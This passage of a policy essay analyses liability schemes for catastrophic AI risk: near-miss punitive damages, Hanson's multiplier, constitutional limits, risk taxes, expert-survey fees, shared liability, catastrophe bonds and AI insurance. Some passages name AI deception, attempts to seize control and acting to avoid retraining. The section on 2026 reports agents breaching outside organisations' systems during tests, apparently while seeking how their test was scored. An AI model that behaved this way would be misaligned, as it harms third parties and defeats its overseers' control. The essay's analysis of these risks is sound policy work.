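Weil's formula contains no collective risk premium. In a second example, he imagines that 100 people in the clinical trial each suffer $100,000 of harm, and that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. He multiplies the probability by the cost to get an *N* of $2 billion, and gives each plaintiff $20 million in punitive damages. Each punitive award is again 200 times the compensatory award, but together the punitive awards only equal the expected harm.

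A court or legislature that wanted to charge a premium could add it to *N*. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) give this some support in a footnote to their article on oil spills. They write that if a disaster would impose large losses on particular risk-averse people, the right measure is the sum those people would find it equally bad to lose for certain.

The earlier estimates suggest how much this would change Weil's $2 billion. As before, *g* measures people's aversion to risk.

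| Who would bear the $1 trillion loss | *N* with a premium, *g* = 2 | *N* with a premium, *g* = 4 | Award to each of the 100 plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole world, in proportion to income | $2.02 billion | $2.04 billion | About $20 million |
| Five million people, who each lose a fifth of their lifetime consumption | $2.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $25 million or $32 million |
| Two million people, who each lose half | $4 billion | $9.4 billion | $40 million or $94 million |

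These multipliers shouldn't be applied to the $80 quadrillion for extinction. That figure comes from what people pay to reduce their own risk of death, so it already reflects how much they want to avoid dying. If the public would pay 40% more than the figure implies to avoid extinction (the 40% is invented), *N* would rise from $80 billion to $112 billion, and the plaintiff who lost $2 million would receive $560 million.

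A jury might also add a premium without saying so. Weil would let it choose any estimate of *N* that a reasonable developer could have reached. If reasonable estimates of the chance of extinction ran from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, a nervous jury could choose the highest and award ten times as much as the 1-in-a-million estimate would justify.

### Hanson's multiplier

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler rule in a 2023 blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself so quickly that people lose control of it. Hanson would make developers strictly liable for certain harms from AI and set the total damages at

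(*M* + *H*) × *F*^*k*,

where *H* is the harm and *k* is how many of eight danger conditions helped to cause it. The conditions include self-improvement, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, and fighting the owner for control. Legislators would choose *M*, a fixed amount added to the harm, and *F*, the factor by which each condition multiplies the damages.

If *M* is $1 million and *F* is 2, a victim who loses $2 million receives $6 million when one condition is present, $48 million with four, and $768 million with all eight. The last figure is almost twice the award Weil's formula produces for the same injury in the extinction example.

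Weil told AXRP that Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts it would. Many of the conditions are matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide whether a system was self-improving enough to count. He also finds the formula arbitrary and sees no good reason to weight every condition equally.

Another problem is that Hanson's formula doesn't include the probability of catastrophe. A developer that made extinction a thousand times less likely would owe the same amount for the same accident unless its precautions removed one of the conditions. The total paid also depends on how many people the system happens to injure, so it could be far more or far less than the expected harm. But a developer could calculate its liability in advance, which it can't easily do under Weil's formula. Weil agrees that a predictable rule would be valuable if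 it approximated the risk well, and thinks a legislature could enact one, but he doesn't think anyone yet knows how to design it.

### Would the Constitution allow it?

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. A state could change that rule by statute, but it can't change the limits that the US Supreme Court has drawn from the Constitution's due process clause. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that Weil's use of punitive damages has no precedent, may violate the clause, and would require a major change across all of tort law.

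One limit is on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a punitive award of $145 million against an insurer that had caused $1 million in harm. It said that few awards significantly above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional, and that when compensatory damages are substantial, an equal amount in punitive damages may be the most a court can allow. Both of Weil's examples have a ratio of 200 to 1.

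Courts have occasionally upheld higher ratios, mostly where the injury was small. In *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), Judge Posner upheld punitive damages of 37 times the harm against a motel that had knowingly rented out rooms infested with bedbugs. Each of the two guests received $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. Participants in a drug trial who had each lost $2 million would find it harder to use this exception.

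*TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) seems more helpful to Weil, because the Supreme Court took potential harm into account. An energy company that tried to cheat another out of oil and gas royalties caused only $19,000 in damage, but the jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much. The Supreme Court upheld the award. According to the main opinion, the scheme could have cost the victim millions of dollars if it had succeeded. The opinion also quoted a state court's example, in which a jury could reasonably make a man pay thousands of dollars for firing a gun into a crowd, even though he broke only a $10 pair of glasses.

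But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court said that the potential harm it had considered in earlier cases was potential harm to the plaintiff. A jury may treat conduct that endangers many people as more blameworthy, but it may not punish the defendant directly for what happened to the others. (The award later survived on other grounds, at about 97 times the compensation.)

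This is a serious problem for Weil's formula, because almost all of *N* is a risk to strangers. The $80 billion in the extinction example comes from a 1-in-a-million risk to each of eight billion people, and the plaintiff's share of it is $10. A court might instead ignore the low probability and count the plaintiff's possible death in full, at $10 million. That would be generous to the plaintiff, since the swindle in *TXO* would have done its damage if it had gone to plan.

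The table shows what each of the 200 plaintiffs could receive if a court applied these limits strictly.

| Limit on punitive damages | Award to each plaintiff | Total | Share of *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 million | $80 billion | 100% |
| Nine times the injury plus the plaintiff's possible death | $108 million | $21.6 billion | 27% |
| Nine times the injury | $18 million | $3.6 billion | 4.5% |
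| The same amount as the injury | $2 million | $400 million | 0.5% |

A limit of this kind also removes the reward for making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the catastrophic firm causes $20 million a year in compensable harm and can owe at most nine times that, or $180 million, in punitive damages. If it buys the safety measure that halves its risk, *N* falls from $950 million to $475 million, but the firm still owes $180 million in punitive damages. The measure again saves it only $25 million, so it again doesn't buy it. The firm could reduce its punitive damages only by causing fewer of the small harms.

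The Supreme Court also compares punitive awards with the fines for similar misconduct. A developer could point out that California's maximum fine for breaking its AI safety law is $1 million. *Penalizing Punitive Damages* (2010), an economic critique of the Court's approach, notes that the Court's modern cases justify punitive awards as punishment for morally reprehensible behaviour. But Weil's damages would apply even to a developer that had done nothing reprehensible.

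Weil admits that these barriers are formidable. He argues that state courts have the power to adopt his proposal, and that it fits what he sees as the main purpose of punitive damages, making up for compensatory damages that deter too little. But he doesn't expect courts to adopt it, since they haven't followed Polinsky and Shavell's more general advice to drop the malice requirement. He puts more hope in legislation. A statute could apply only to AI, which would answer Trout's worry about the rest of tort law. It could also specify in advance what developers might owe, which Weil thinks might satisfy much of the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice. Notice alone would not overcome *Philip Morris*, though, because the award would still punish the developer for endangering people outside the lawsuit.

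### If the culprit is sure to be found

Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that punitive damages serve no deterrent purpose after a catastrophe whose cause is obvious, because the standard multiplier on damages only makes up for harm that is never traced to whoever caused it. Cohen applies the same reasoning to the Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon oil spills.

Both conclusions require the responsible firm to pay for all the harm. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would ensure this by requiring firms to show that they could pay for most accidents, and by taxing them in advance on the expected harm beyond that amount. A developer that paid this tax would already bear the full expected harm, so near-miss damages would charge it twice for the same risk. Without the tax, the firm that causes the catastrophe avoids paying for 95% of the harm, even if everyone knows it is to blame. Their argument is therefore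 a good reason to choose between the tax and near-miss damages, but it doesn't show that near-miss damages are useless where there is no tax.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser also worry that jurors judge a company by how much harm it did, without asking whether it sensibly balanced risk and cost. Under Weil's scheme, jurors would have to think about the largest harm imaginable, so this problem may be worse than in an oil spill case, where they can see the damage.

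### Can a jury estimate the chance of a catastrophe?

Trout expects the estimates to be improvised, to vary widely and to miss much of what experts know. If juries could accept any estimate in the range mentioned earlier, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, the plaintiff who lost $2 million could receive anything from $40 million to $4 billion.

Weil gives two replies. First, every policy on catastrophic risk depends on an estimate of how large the risk is, even if that estimate is unstated. A jury at least decides after a particular system has failed in a particular way, so it has some evidence about the danger. Second, errors don't matter much if they are as likely to be too high as too low, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

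The second reply is weaker when awards are close to what a developer owns. Suppose the right award is $80 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $140 billion, which is correct on average. A developer that can pay only $50 billion will pay either $20 billion or $50 billion, so it expects to pay $35 billion. Because its payments are capped at what it owns, the more awards vary around the same average, the less it expects to pay.

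Trout also doubts that such awards would teach developers much about which precautions to take, and suggests that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. The sums involved make this plausible. If a developer faced $80 billion in punitive damages and could pay them, lawyers who reduced its chance of losing by one percentage point would be worth up to $800 million. Other large lawsuits also encourage spending on lawyers, but in few of them do the damages depend so heavily on a number that experts can dispute indefinitely.

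Weil would add compulsory insurance, with more cover required for more dangerous systems. An insurer would estimate the awards in advance and set the premium to match, so the developer would start paying when it deployed the system. This would also help with developers who believe their systems are safe and so don't expect to pay damages. Insurance would give developers a clearer signal of their likely liability only if insurers could predict the awards better than developers can, and an insurer that couldn't might refuse to cover them.

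Trout prefers a government fee that developers pay before any accident, but *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) also proposes strict but limited liability for events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have". A near miss would then determine which liability rule applies. A court would have to decide whether a catastrophe could easily have happened, which is simpler than deciding whether its probability was 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100,000.

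### Preventing only the small harms

A developer could also avoid near-miss damages by preventing the small injuries that people could sue over, without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose it has $1 billion to spend. Research that halves the chance of extinction would save it $40 billion in expected punitive damages. Filters that prevent all the small injuries would save it the entire $80 billion, so it would choose the filters. The public would then lose both the awards and the warnings that those injuries would have provided.

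Weil calls this a potential "Goodhart problem", after the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. He responds by giving the elasticities heavy weight, so that the largest awards go to injuries a developer can prevent only by making its system safer in general. A developer might easily filter out billing errors, but it may have to change the system's objectives to stop the system from deceiving people.

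The formula does discourage partial suppression. If the developer prevented three-quarters of the injuries without reducing the risk of extinction, *CT* would fall from $400 million to $100 million, but the remaining plaintiffs would still share $80 billion. Someone who lost $2 million would receive $1.6 billion. The formula has this weakness only when the developer can prevent every compensable injury, because the elasticities determine each plaintiff's share and no plaintiff would be left to receive one.

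A developer that expected a small accident to cost it billions would have a strong reason to hide it, since concealment is cheaper than prevention. Many victims of a computer breach can't tell that an AI was responsible. Damages for harms that often go undetected would have to be even higher to make up for the cases that are missed. The law would also need to punish concealment separately, or it would discourage developers from sharing the information that others need to avoid the same failure.

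### Catastrophes that give no warning

The scheme depends on a system causing some limited injury before it causes a catastrophe. Trout thinks harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, raised a related worry about very capable systems, which might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Failures in a developer's own tests may also be informative, but nobody can sue over them if they cause no injury.

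Weil replies that a system can reveal itself in several ways. It might have a narrow goal and not care about getting caught once it has achieved it, or it might try to seize control and fail. It might also act before its chances are best because it expects its developer to retrain it, which might change its goals. Weil adds that the scheme doesn't need many near misses. If the law is clear in advance, developers only need to think that at least one is likely before any catastrophe. Ideally, the threat of punitive damages would lead them to prevent every near miss.

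The important quantity is therefore the probability of a near miss, but the formula is ambiguous about how to account for it. Weil defines *CT* as the total *expected* compensable harm, but his explanation of how to estimate it refers to the harm the system has actually done. The difference is large if near misses are rare. If a system has only a 1-in-10 chance of causing its $400 million of compensable harm, the expected harm is $40 million, but the actual harm when a near miss happens is $400 million.

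| How juries measure *CT* | *CT* | Punitive damages if the harm occurs | Average punitive damages if the developer could pay anything | Average if it can pay $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm actually done | $400 million | $80 billion | $8 billion | About $5 billion |
| Harm expected in advance | $40 million | $800 billion | $80 billion | About $5 billion |

Basing the award on the actual harm charges the developer for only a tenth of *N*. Basing it on the expected harm gives the right average, for the same reason that courts should multiply damages when injurers often escape detection. But it also makes the award ten times as large, which is more than any developer could pay. Under either method, a developer with $50 billion would expect to pay about $5 billion, a sixteenth of the expected harm. If near misses were rarer, the expected payment would be even smaller.

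In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledges that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warnings. He sees no strong reason to think such risks are common, but says other policies would be needed if they were. He also lists harms that his scheme can't cover even when there are many warnings. For example, if one company published a model and a rival in another country learned from it, a third company might rush to release an unsafe system to stay ahead. The victims couldn't realistically hold the first company liable.

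### The breaches of 2026 as near misses

In 2026, AI agents from two leading developers broke into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. These breaches did limited harm to identifiable victims before any catastrophe, which counts against the view that dangerous systems will give no usable warning.

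The known breaches are weaker evidence about systems capable enough to hide what they do, since somebody noticed each of these breaches. It is also unclear how close any of them came to a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored. If so, their goal was narrow, and OpenAI could argue that *N* was small. Weil replies to such arguments that a narrow goal helps the developer only if the developer had good reason beforehand to be confident that the goal was narrow.

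The parties would also dispute the elasticity. Better barriers between the agents and the internet would have prevented the Hugging Face breach and might also contain a more dangerous system, which suggests a high elasticity. But if OpenAI could have prevented the breach by closing one particular gap, that fix might have barely reduced the wider risk.

Suppose Hugging Face sued and proved $10 million in costs, a figure invented for illustration. Under current California law, it could win punitive damages only if it had clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud and connected that conduct to OpenAI's senior management. Carelessness in setting up a test would not be enough. If it met that standard, a court that followed the single-digit guideline would probably award no more than about $90 million in punitive damages, nine times its proven costs.

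Under Weil's formula, the punitive damages would depend on the risk of catastrophe that a reasonable developer would have foreseen. As the only plaintiff, Hugging Face would receive all of *N*.

| Chance of extinction from the system | Punitive damages under Weil's formula | Multiple of the $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | $80 million | 8 |
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | 80 |
| 1 in a million | $80 billion | 8,000 |

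A $90 million award would cover the expected harm only if the chance of extinction were below about 1 in 890 million. Few experts who take the danger seriously would put it that low for a leading developer's most capable model. But no existing test could show a jury whether the chance is 1 in a million or 1 in a billion.

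## Could developers be charged before any accident happens?

Courts can't award near-miss damages until a small accident has happened, and a dangerous system may never cause one. A tax or an insurance premium avoids this problem because the developer pays it before any accident happens.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser proposed a charge of this kind after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. BP was rich enough to pay for the damage, but almost any other company would have gone bankrupt and left much of the loss with the victims. Under their "two-tier" scheme, the company in charge of a dangerous activity would be strictly liable, without a cap, for the harm it caused. Before starting, it would have to show that it and its insurers could pay for most accidents. It would also pay a tax equal to the expected harm beyond what they could pay.

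For deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggested that a company should be able to pay $20 billion, the size of the compensation fund that BP set up. American rules at the time usually required $10 million to $35 million. Under their proposal, victims would claim only from the company operating the well, which could write contracts that let it recover money from its contractors. The 2010 spill had eight main causes involving three companies, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser thought it impossible to divide the blame among them. An AI disaster could similarly involve a developer, a cloud provider and the business that used the model.

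The firm in the earlier examples that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss expects to pay $50 million a year in damages. A yearly tax of $950 million would bring its total expected payment to $1 billion, which equals the expected harm. The firm would then buy the $100 million safety measure that halves the risk, because the measure would save it $25 million in expected damages and $475 million in tax.

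The total of tax and expected liability doesn't depend on how rich the firm is. A start-up with $1 billion and an equally dangerous system would have an expected liability of only $1 million a year, but it would owe $999 million in tax. The start-up might go ahead even if it couldn't pay damages, but if it couldn't pay the tax, it would have to stop or make the system safer.

The same is true of much larger harms. In the earlier example of a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction, the tax would be $80 billion a year. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could pay it only if it cut the chance to 1 in 4 million, and even then the tax would take its entire turnover.

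The incentive works only if the tax falls when the firm becomes safer, so Viscusi and Zeckhauser would base the tax on each firm's own risk. If officials charged every developer the industry average, the safety measure would save the catastrophic firm little more than the original $25 million, and the firm would again reject the measure.

The tax could also fund compensation, but slowly. At $950 million a year, the government would need 1,000 years to collect the $950 billion that the firm could not pay, so it would have to promise victims that it would cover any shortfall if the disaster came sooner. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that public funds of this type, such as the one that guarantees American pensions, tend to collect far less than the cost of the risks they cover.

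Viscusi and Zeckhauser prefer damages to the tax wherever a firm can pay damages, because a court only has to measure a loss that has happened, while a tax official has to estimate the probability of every loss that could happen. In oil drilling, the tax would cover only spills worse than Deepwater Horizon. For the catastrophic firm, it would make up 95% of the charge, so the scheme would depend mostly on the tax, which Viscusi and Zeckhauser trust less than damages.

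### Selling a slice of the risk

Viscusi and Zeckhauser later suggested a way to set the tax without relying on officials' estimates. Other oil companies or insurers would bid to cover a share, say 5%, of any damage beyond what the firm could pay. The lowest bid would win, and the government would use that price to set the tax on the other 95%.

For the catastrophic firm, a 5% slice of the excess is $47.5 billion, with an expected loss of $47.5 million a year. If an insurer covered that slice for exactly its expected loss, the firm would pay the insurer $47.5 million and the government 19 times as much, $902.5 million. The total of $950 million is the right amount because it equals the expected annual loss on the whole excess.

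The auction is attractive because bidders may understand the technology better than officials do, and they lose their own money if they guess wrong. But this works only if the winner can pay. A bidder with $5 billion in assets could lose at most $5 billion, so it might take the slice for little more than $5 million a year. Multiplying that bid by 20 would give a total charge of about $100 million instead of $950 million. The auction would then just move the original problem from the developer to the bidder. To prevent this, the government could require bidders to set the money aside in advance, but few could set aside $47.5 billion.

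A smaller share of the excess would be easier to sell. If the government auctioned 0.1% of it, the winner would need only $950 million. But the total charge would be 1,000 times the winning bid, so if the winner added $1 million to its bid to cover legal fees, the charge would rise by $1 billion.

Bidders also want to be paid for taking the risk. If the lowest bid for the 5% slice were three times the expected loss, or $142.5 million, the total charge would be $2.85 billion. Viscusi and Zeckhauser say the tax should equal the expected harm, but their auction would set it at whatever private bidders demand, which is probably higher than the expected harm.

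### Asking experts for the probability

Trout would get the probability from a survey instead. Developers would have to join a government programme and pay a fee for each training run if they trained models above a certain size, measured by computing power and adjusted for how efficiently their methods use it. A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate how likely they were. If the agency put the uncovered harm at $950 billion and the experts put the chance at 1 in 1,000 per training run, the fee would be $950 million.

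Developers know most about their systems but would pay less if they understated the danger. Trout hopes to get honest answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The agency then pays a bonus for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 30% of experts put the risk above 1 in 1,000, but the group expected only 20% to do so, those 30% earn the bonus. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so each expects the group to underestimate how common that opinion is. They therefore expect to earn the most by answering honestly, as long as they think most others are doing the same.

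A bonus is small compared with a fee of $950 million, so Trout also suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Those answers would then affect only its competitors' fees, so it would gain nothing by understating the risk unless the developers colluded. Trout would punish collusion with heavy fines and make sure that most respondents were independent experts.

The method rewards experts for answering honestly, but they can all honestly make the same mistake. The fee also depends on how the agency combines their answers. Suppose 60% of experts put the risk at 1 in 10,000 and 40% put it at 1 in 100. The median answer gives a fee of $95 million, while the average gives about $3.9 billion. The average is the right one for calculating expected harm, but it lets the more pessimistic 40% determine almost the whole fee.

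Trout criticises the old American nuclear fee for giving owners no reason to run their plants more carefully. His own fee could have a similar weakness. If it depended only on the size of the training run, the catastrophic firm would owe the same amount with or without the safety measure. Experts might lower their estimates in the next yearly survey, but competitors who had not bought the measure would benefit too. The fee would reward the firm itself only if the survey covered each developer separately.

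The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. Under the usual formula, a project that received $1 million from each of five developers would end up with $25 million, while one that received $5 million from a single developer would get nothing extra. This favours research that the whole industry can use, which no company has much reason to fund alone.

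### Compulsory insurance up to a cap

For disasters that insurers could partly cover, Trout would make the developer strictly liable, protect everyone else in the supply chain from claims, and cap the developer's liability. The cap would be well above what the developer owns, and the developer would have to insure up to it. Above some level, Trout's example being $200 billion, raising the cap probably wouldn't make developers more careful and would only make them do less.

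With a $200 billion cap, the catastrophic firm's expected liability would be $200 million a year, a fifth of the full expected harm. At a price equal to the expected loss, the safety measure would save the firm $100 million, which is what the measure costs. If a different measure cost $300 million and also halved the risk, society would still benefit from it, but the firm would refuse it because it would save the firm only $100 million. Trout's claim about the cap is therefore right only if developers have few expensive ways to become safer. A higher cap would also make developers do less, which is an advantage if a system's dangers outweigh its benefits.

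Trout's better argument for compulsory insurance is that it also charges developers too confident in their systems to worry about lawsuits, and those developers may move the fastest.

### Making rivals pay the rest

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if the developer responsible for a disaster can't pay all the damages, the other leading developers should pay the rest. He bases this on American state funds through which insurers cover a failed insurer's customers. Developers would owe nothing until after a disaster, but each would have a reason to watch its rivals beforehand. Friedman expects them to set up a joint insurance company, with riskier members contributing more.

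Suppose there are five developers, including the catastrophic firm, and each can pay $50 billion. A $1 trillion disaster would bankrupt all five and still leave $750 billion unpaid, but the expected payments for this firm's risk would rise from $50 million to $250 million a year. The firm would still save only $25 million by buying the safety measure, but its four rivals would also save $25 million each, bringing the total to $125 million, more than the measure costs. The rivals would gain by paying most of the measure's cost, or by refusing to do business with the firm until it bought the measure itself.

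They would first have to agree. Each would prefer the other three to pay, and competition law might discourage them from negotiating, so Friedman suggests explicitly exempting safety agreements from that law.

American reactor owners already share a similar bill equally. Friedman would instead divide the bill among AI developers according to risk, estimated from computing power, model size and revenue from AI products. These mostly measure a developer's size, so a careful large company could owe more than a reckless small one, and could reduce its share more easily by shrinking than by improving its safety.

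One objection is that a developer will take more risks if its rivals have to pay for them. Friedman would therefore make the responsible firm use up its own money before anyone else paid. He also points out that competitors are better placed to supervise the developer than the public, which bears the unpaid losses now. A more serious problem may be that a disaster caused by one AI company would probably reduce the value of them all, leaving the rivals with less money just when they needed it.

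### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass on some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, which keeps it in safe assets. They receive regular payments, and get their money back at the end of the term if no specified disaster happens. If one does, the money pays for the damage. The victims don't have to worry that the investors will go bankrupt, because the money is already in the fund.

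AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue such bonds, voluntarily or as a condition of a licence. An independent index would rate each developer's safety, and developers with worse ratings would pay investors more. The contract would have to define what counts as a disaster. A court judgment would be an accurate test but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power, would release the money sooner but might not correspond to real harm. The bonds could instead pay out when total losses from AI across the industry pass a set level, which would avoid arguments about who was responsible but weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

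The article assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want 10% to 14% a year in return. A developer with a $100 million bond would therefore pay $10 million to $14 million a year for cover that paid out $2 million a year on average, or five to seven times the expected loss. According to AI Frontiers, figures from Artemis, a publication that follows the catastrophe bond market, show multiples of roughly 2 to 5 for existing bonds, with the highest for risks that are new or hard to model.

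The first AI bonds would be small. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, AI Frontiers calculates that they could raise $350 million to $500 million of cover, and perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion within some years. Even $5 billion would pay for only 0.5% of a $1 trillion disaster. The bonds might be more useful for showing how risky investors think AI is than for compensating victims.

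### Do investors want the same premium as society?

A government that based its charge on private prices would add a risk premium without deciding to. The table applies the multiples to the $950 million in annual expected harm that the catastrophic firm cannot cover. The range for ordinary insurance is Franzoni's estimate of what insurers add for their costs.

| How the government sets the charge | Multiple of expected loss | Yearly charge |
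|---|---|---|
| Tax at the expected harm | 1 | $950 million |
| Ordinary insurance prices | 1.3 to 1.4 | $1.24 billion to $1.33 billion |
| Past catastrophe bonds | 2 to 5 | $1.9 billion to $4.75 billion |
| AI bonds as AI Frontiers would price them | 5 to 7 | $4.75 billion to $6.65 billion |

These multiples look similar to the collective risk premiums calculated earlier, which ranged from almost nothing to several times the expected loss. But society's premium depends on how the loss affects the victims, while investors in a catastrophe bond would want the same payment whether the $1 trillion loss took 1% of everybody's yearly income or half of what two million people had.

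Investors don't lose enough to need such a large premium on the same grounds either. If someone puts 1% of their wealth into a bond and the rest is safe, then with *g* at 2 they need only about 1% more than the expected loss to make up for the risk. A multiple of 2 to 5 must mostly reflect other things, such as the cost of setting up the bond and of tying up money for years. Investors also fear that the developer knows something they don't. Trout notes that insurers charge extra when they are unsure of the odds, probably because the insurer offering the lowest price for a risk is likely to be the one that has underestimated it most.

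These are real costs, and a developer that buys private cover should pay them, but multiplying them is a mistake. In the auction where the winning bid was three times the expected loss, the winner received $95 million a year more than its expected loss for standing ready to pay $47.5 billion. The government would then collect 19 times that extra amount, about $1.8 billion, although no investor had tied up any money for the other 95%. If the government compensated the victims through taxes, the premium would be only 3% to 7% for an economy the size of America's, as calculated earlier. That would add about $30 million to $70 million to the expected loss of $950 million.

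The investors' premium is closer to society's when the disaster makes them poorer too. AI Frontiers predicts that a serious AI disaster would lower AI companies' share prices, so bondholders could lose money on both their bonds and their shares. It suggests they could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, but that couldn't protect everyone if a disaster halved consumption worldwide. With *g* at 2, a dollar would then be worth four times as much as usual, and investors would want about four times the expected loss to take on a small slice of the risk. For society as a whole, the expected loss plus the premium would be only twice the expected loss, because the first dollars people lose hurt less than the last. The price of a small slice reflects only the last dollars, so scaling it up to the whole risk still charges too much.

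For extinction, by contrast, a tax based on bond prices would be too low, because it would leave that risk out completely. Bondholders would have no use for their money if AI killed everyone, so a well-informed investor would charge nothing for promising to give it up in that event.

In *Evaluating policies to attain the optimal exposure to nuclear risk*, Eberl and Jus tried to use investors' knowledge without making them carry the whole risk. They calculated that covering every nuclear plant in the world with $200 billion of bonds each would take more than $80 trillion. Instead, they would have each plant issue about $100 million of catastrophe bonds. The regulator would work out the probability of an accident from the extra interest investors demanded, multiply it by the remaining cost of an accident, and charge the plant the result as a fee. The plant would issue new bonds every two or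 three years, so if it became safer, it would soon pay less.

Eberl and Jus call this fee actuarially fair, meaning equal to the expected loss. But they treat the extra interest as reflecting only the chance of an accident. If investors in the catastrophic firm's bonds demanded extra interest equal to three times their expected loss, the regulator would infer a yearly chance of 3 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. The fee would then be $2.85 billion, the same as in the auction.

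The regulator could divide the extra interest by the usual multiple before calculating the fee. This would remove most of the premium if the multiple were known, but it varies. A regulator that assumed 2 when investors wanted 5 would charge about $2.4 billion, and one that assumed 5 when they wanted 2 would charge $380 million. The fee would be even harder to set for very unlikely disasters. If investors wouldn't tie up their money for less than an extra 1% a year, a risk of 1 in 1,000 would look like a risk of 1 in 100, and dividing by 5 would still leave the fee twice as high as it should be.

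Once the regulator has removed the investors' premium, a legislature that wants a collective risk premium can add one openly. Trout's scheme would also allow this, since the agency could give extra weight to disasters that would ruin their victims. If the $1 trillion loss would fall on the five million residents of one city, the agency could raise the full charge from $1 billion to the $1.25 billion calculated earlier with *g* at 2. Unlike a price set by investors, that figure would come from a stated judgment about the victims, which voters and developers could dispute.

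### What insurers offered in 2026

Businesses that use AI already have some cover they didn't ask for, because their ordinary policies often don't mention AI and so may pay for accidents it causes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this "silent" cover made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Insurers hadn't priced it, and many probably didn't know how much they had.

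Insurers have begun to withdraw coverage for AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy terms for the industry, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. State regulators had approved more than 80% of such filings when Trout and colleagues wrote their report.

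A few specialist insurers have started selling policies that explicitly cover AI. These pay for losses such as false statements by a chatbot, leaked data, copyright infringement and reputational damage, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe the policies as expensive and often narrow, and say the largest businesses will need 10 to 100 times as much coverage.

This coverage falls far short of what the catastrophic firm would need. A $50 million policy would pay 0.005% of a $1 trillion loss. The new policies also mostly cover companies that use AI in their work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the models behind more than 80% of business use, so a fault in one model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. That may be sensible for insurers,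 but it would leave the risk that a frontier developer creates uninsured.

Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on safety standards. They expect disasters costing tens of billions to strain private insurers, and anything much larger to need government support. Their plan would combine ordinary insurance, catastrophe bonds, a company through which developers insure one another, and a government guarantee for the largest losses. The lead author and several co-authors work for a company that stands to gain if the market grows, so their estimates call for some caution. But they have little reason to understate what insurers can cover, so their view that private insurers can't handle the largest disasters alone is fairly convincing.

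### If nobody can price the risk

The main objection to charging in advance is that nobody knows the right amount. Insurers usually estimate a risk from past claims, and there have been no claims for an AI catastrophe. Even ordinary AI claims soon go out of date, because the systems change so fast.

But charging the catastrophic firm nothing undercharges it by $950 million a year, and a rough estimate could do much better. If officials set the tax at a third of the right amount, about $317 million, the safety measure would still save the firm about $183 million a year in tax and expected damages, so the firm would buy it. At a tenth of the right amount, the measure would save only about $73 million, and the firm would refuse it. If the tax were three times too high, the firm would be willing to spend up to $1.45 billion a year on a measure worth $500 million, or might abandon a useful project.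 So the tax can work despite moderate errors, but experts' estimates of the worst AI risks can differ by a factor of 100 or more.

Better evidence could narrow that range. Trout and colleagues want insurers to set prices partly from tests of the system, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, much as cyber insurers use simulated attacks. They also suggest that governments share summary scores from classified tests of whether a model could help with weapons or hacking. These tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are less useful for predicting how often someone will use it or how far the resulting harm will spread.

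AI Frontiers argues that a failed sale of AI catastrophe bonds would also be informative, because investors' refusal to buy them at a plausible price would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also refuse because they couldn't understand the risk, or because they already owned too many technology shares.

Insurers' experience with cyberattacks gives some support to both sides. They began selling cover for a fast-changing risk with little history, and a market developed. But for about a decade they were exposed to cyber losses through policies that didn't mention cyber risk, and courts spent years deciding what those policies meant. Insurers still don't agree on what counts as a "cyber event". They learned to exclude many of the worst cases, including attacks by foreign states and failures of critical infrastructure, and catastrophe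 bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Cyber insurance is good evidence that insurers can learn to price frequent, limited losses, but it provides little evidence about whether they can price a catastrophe.

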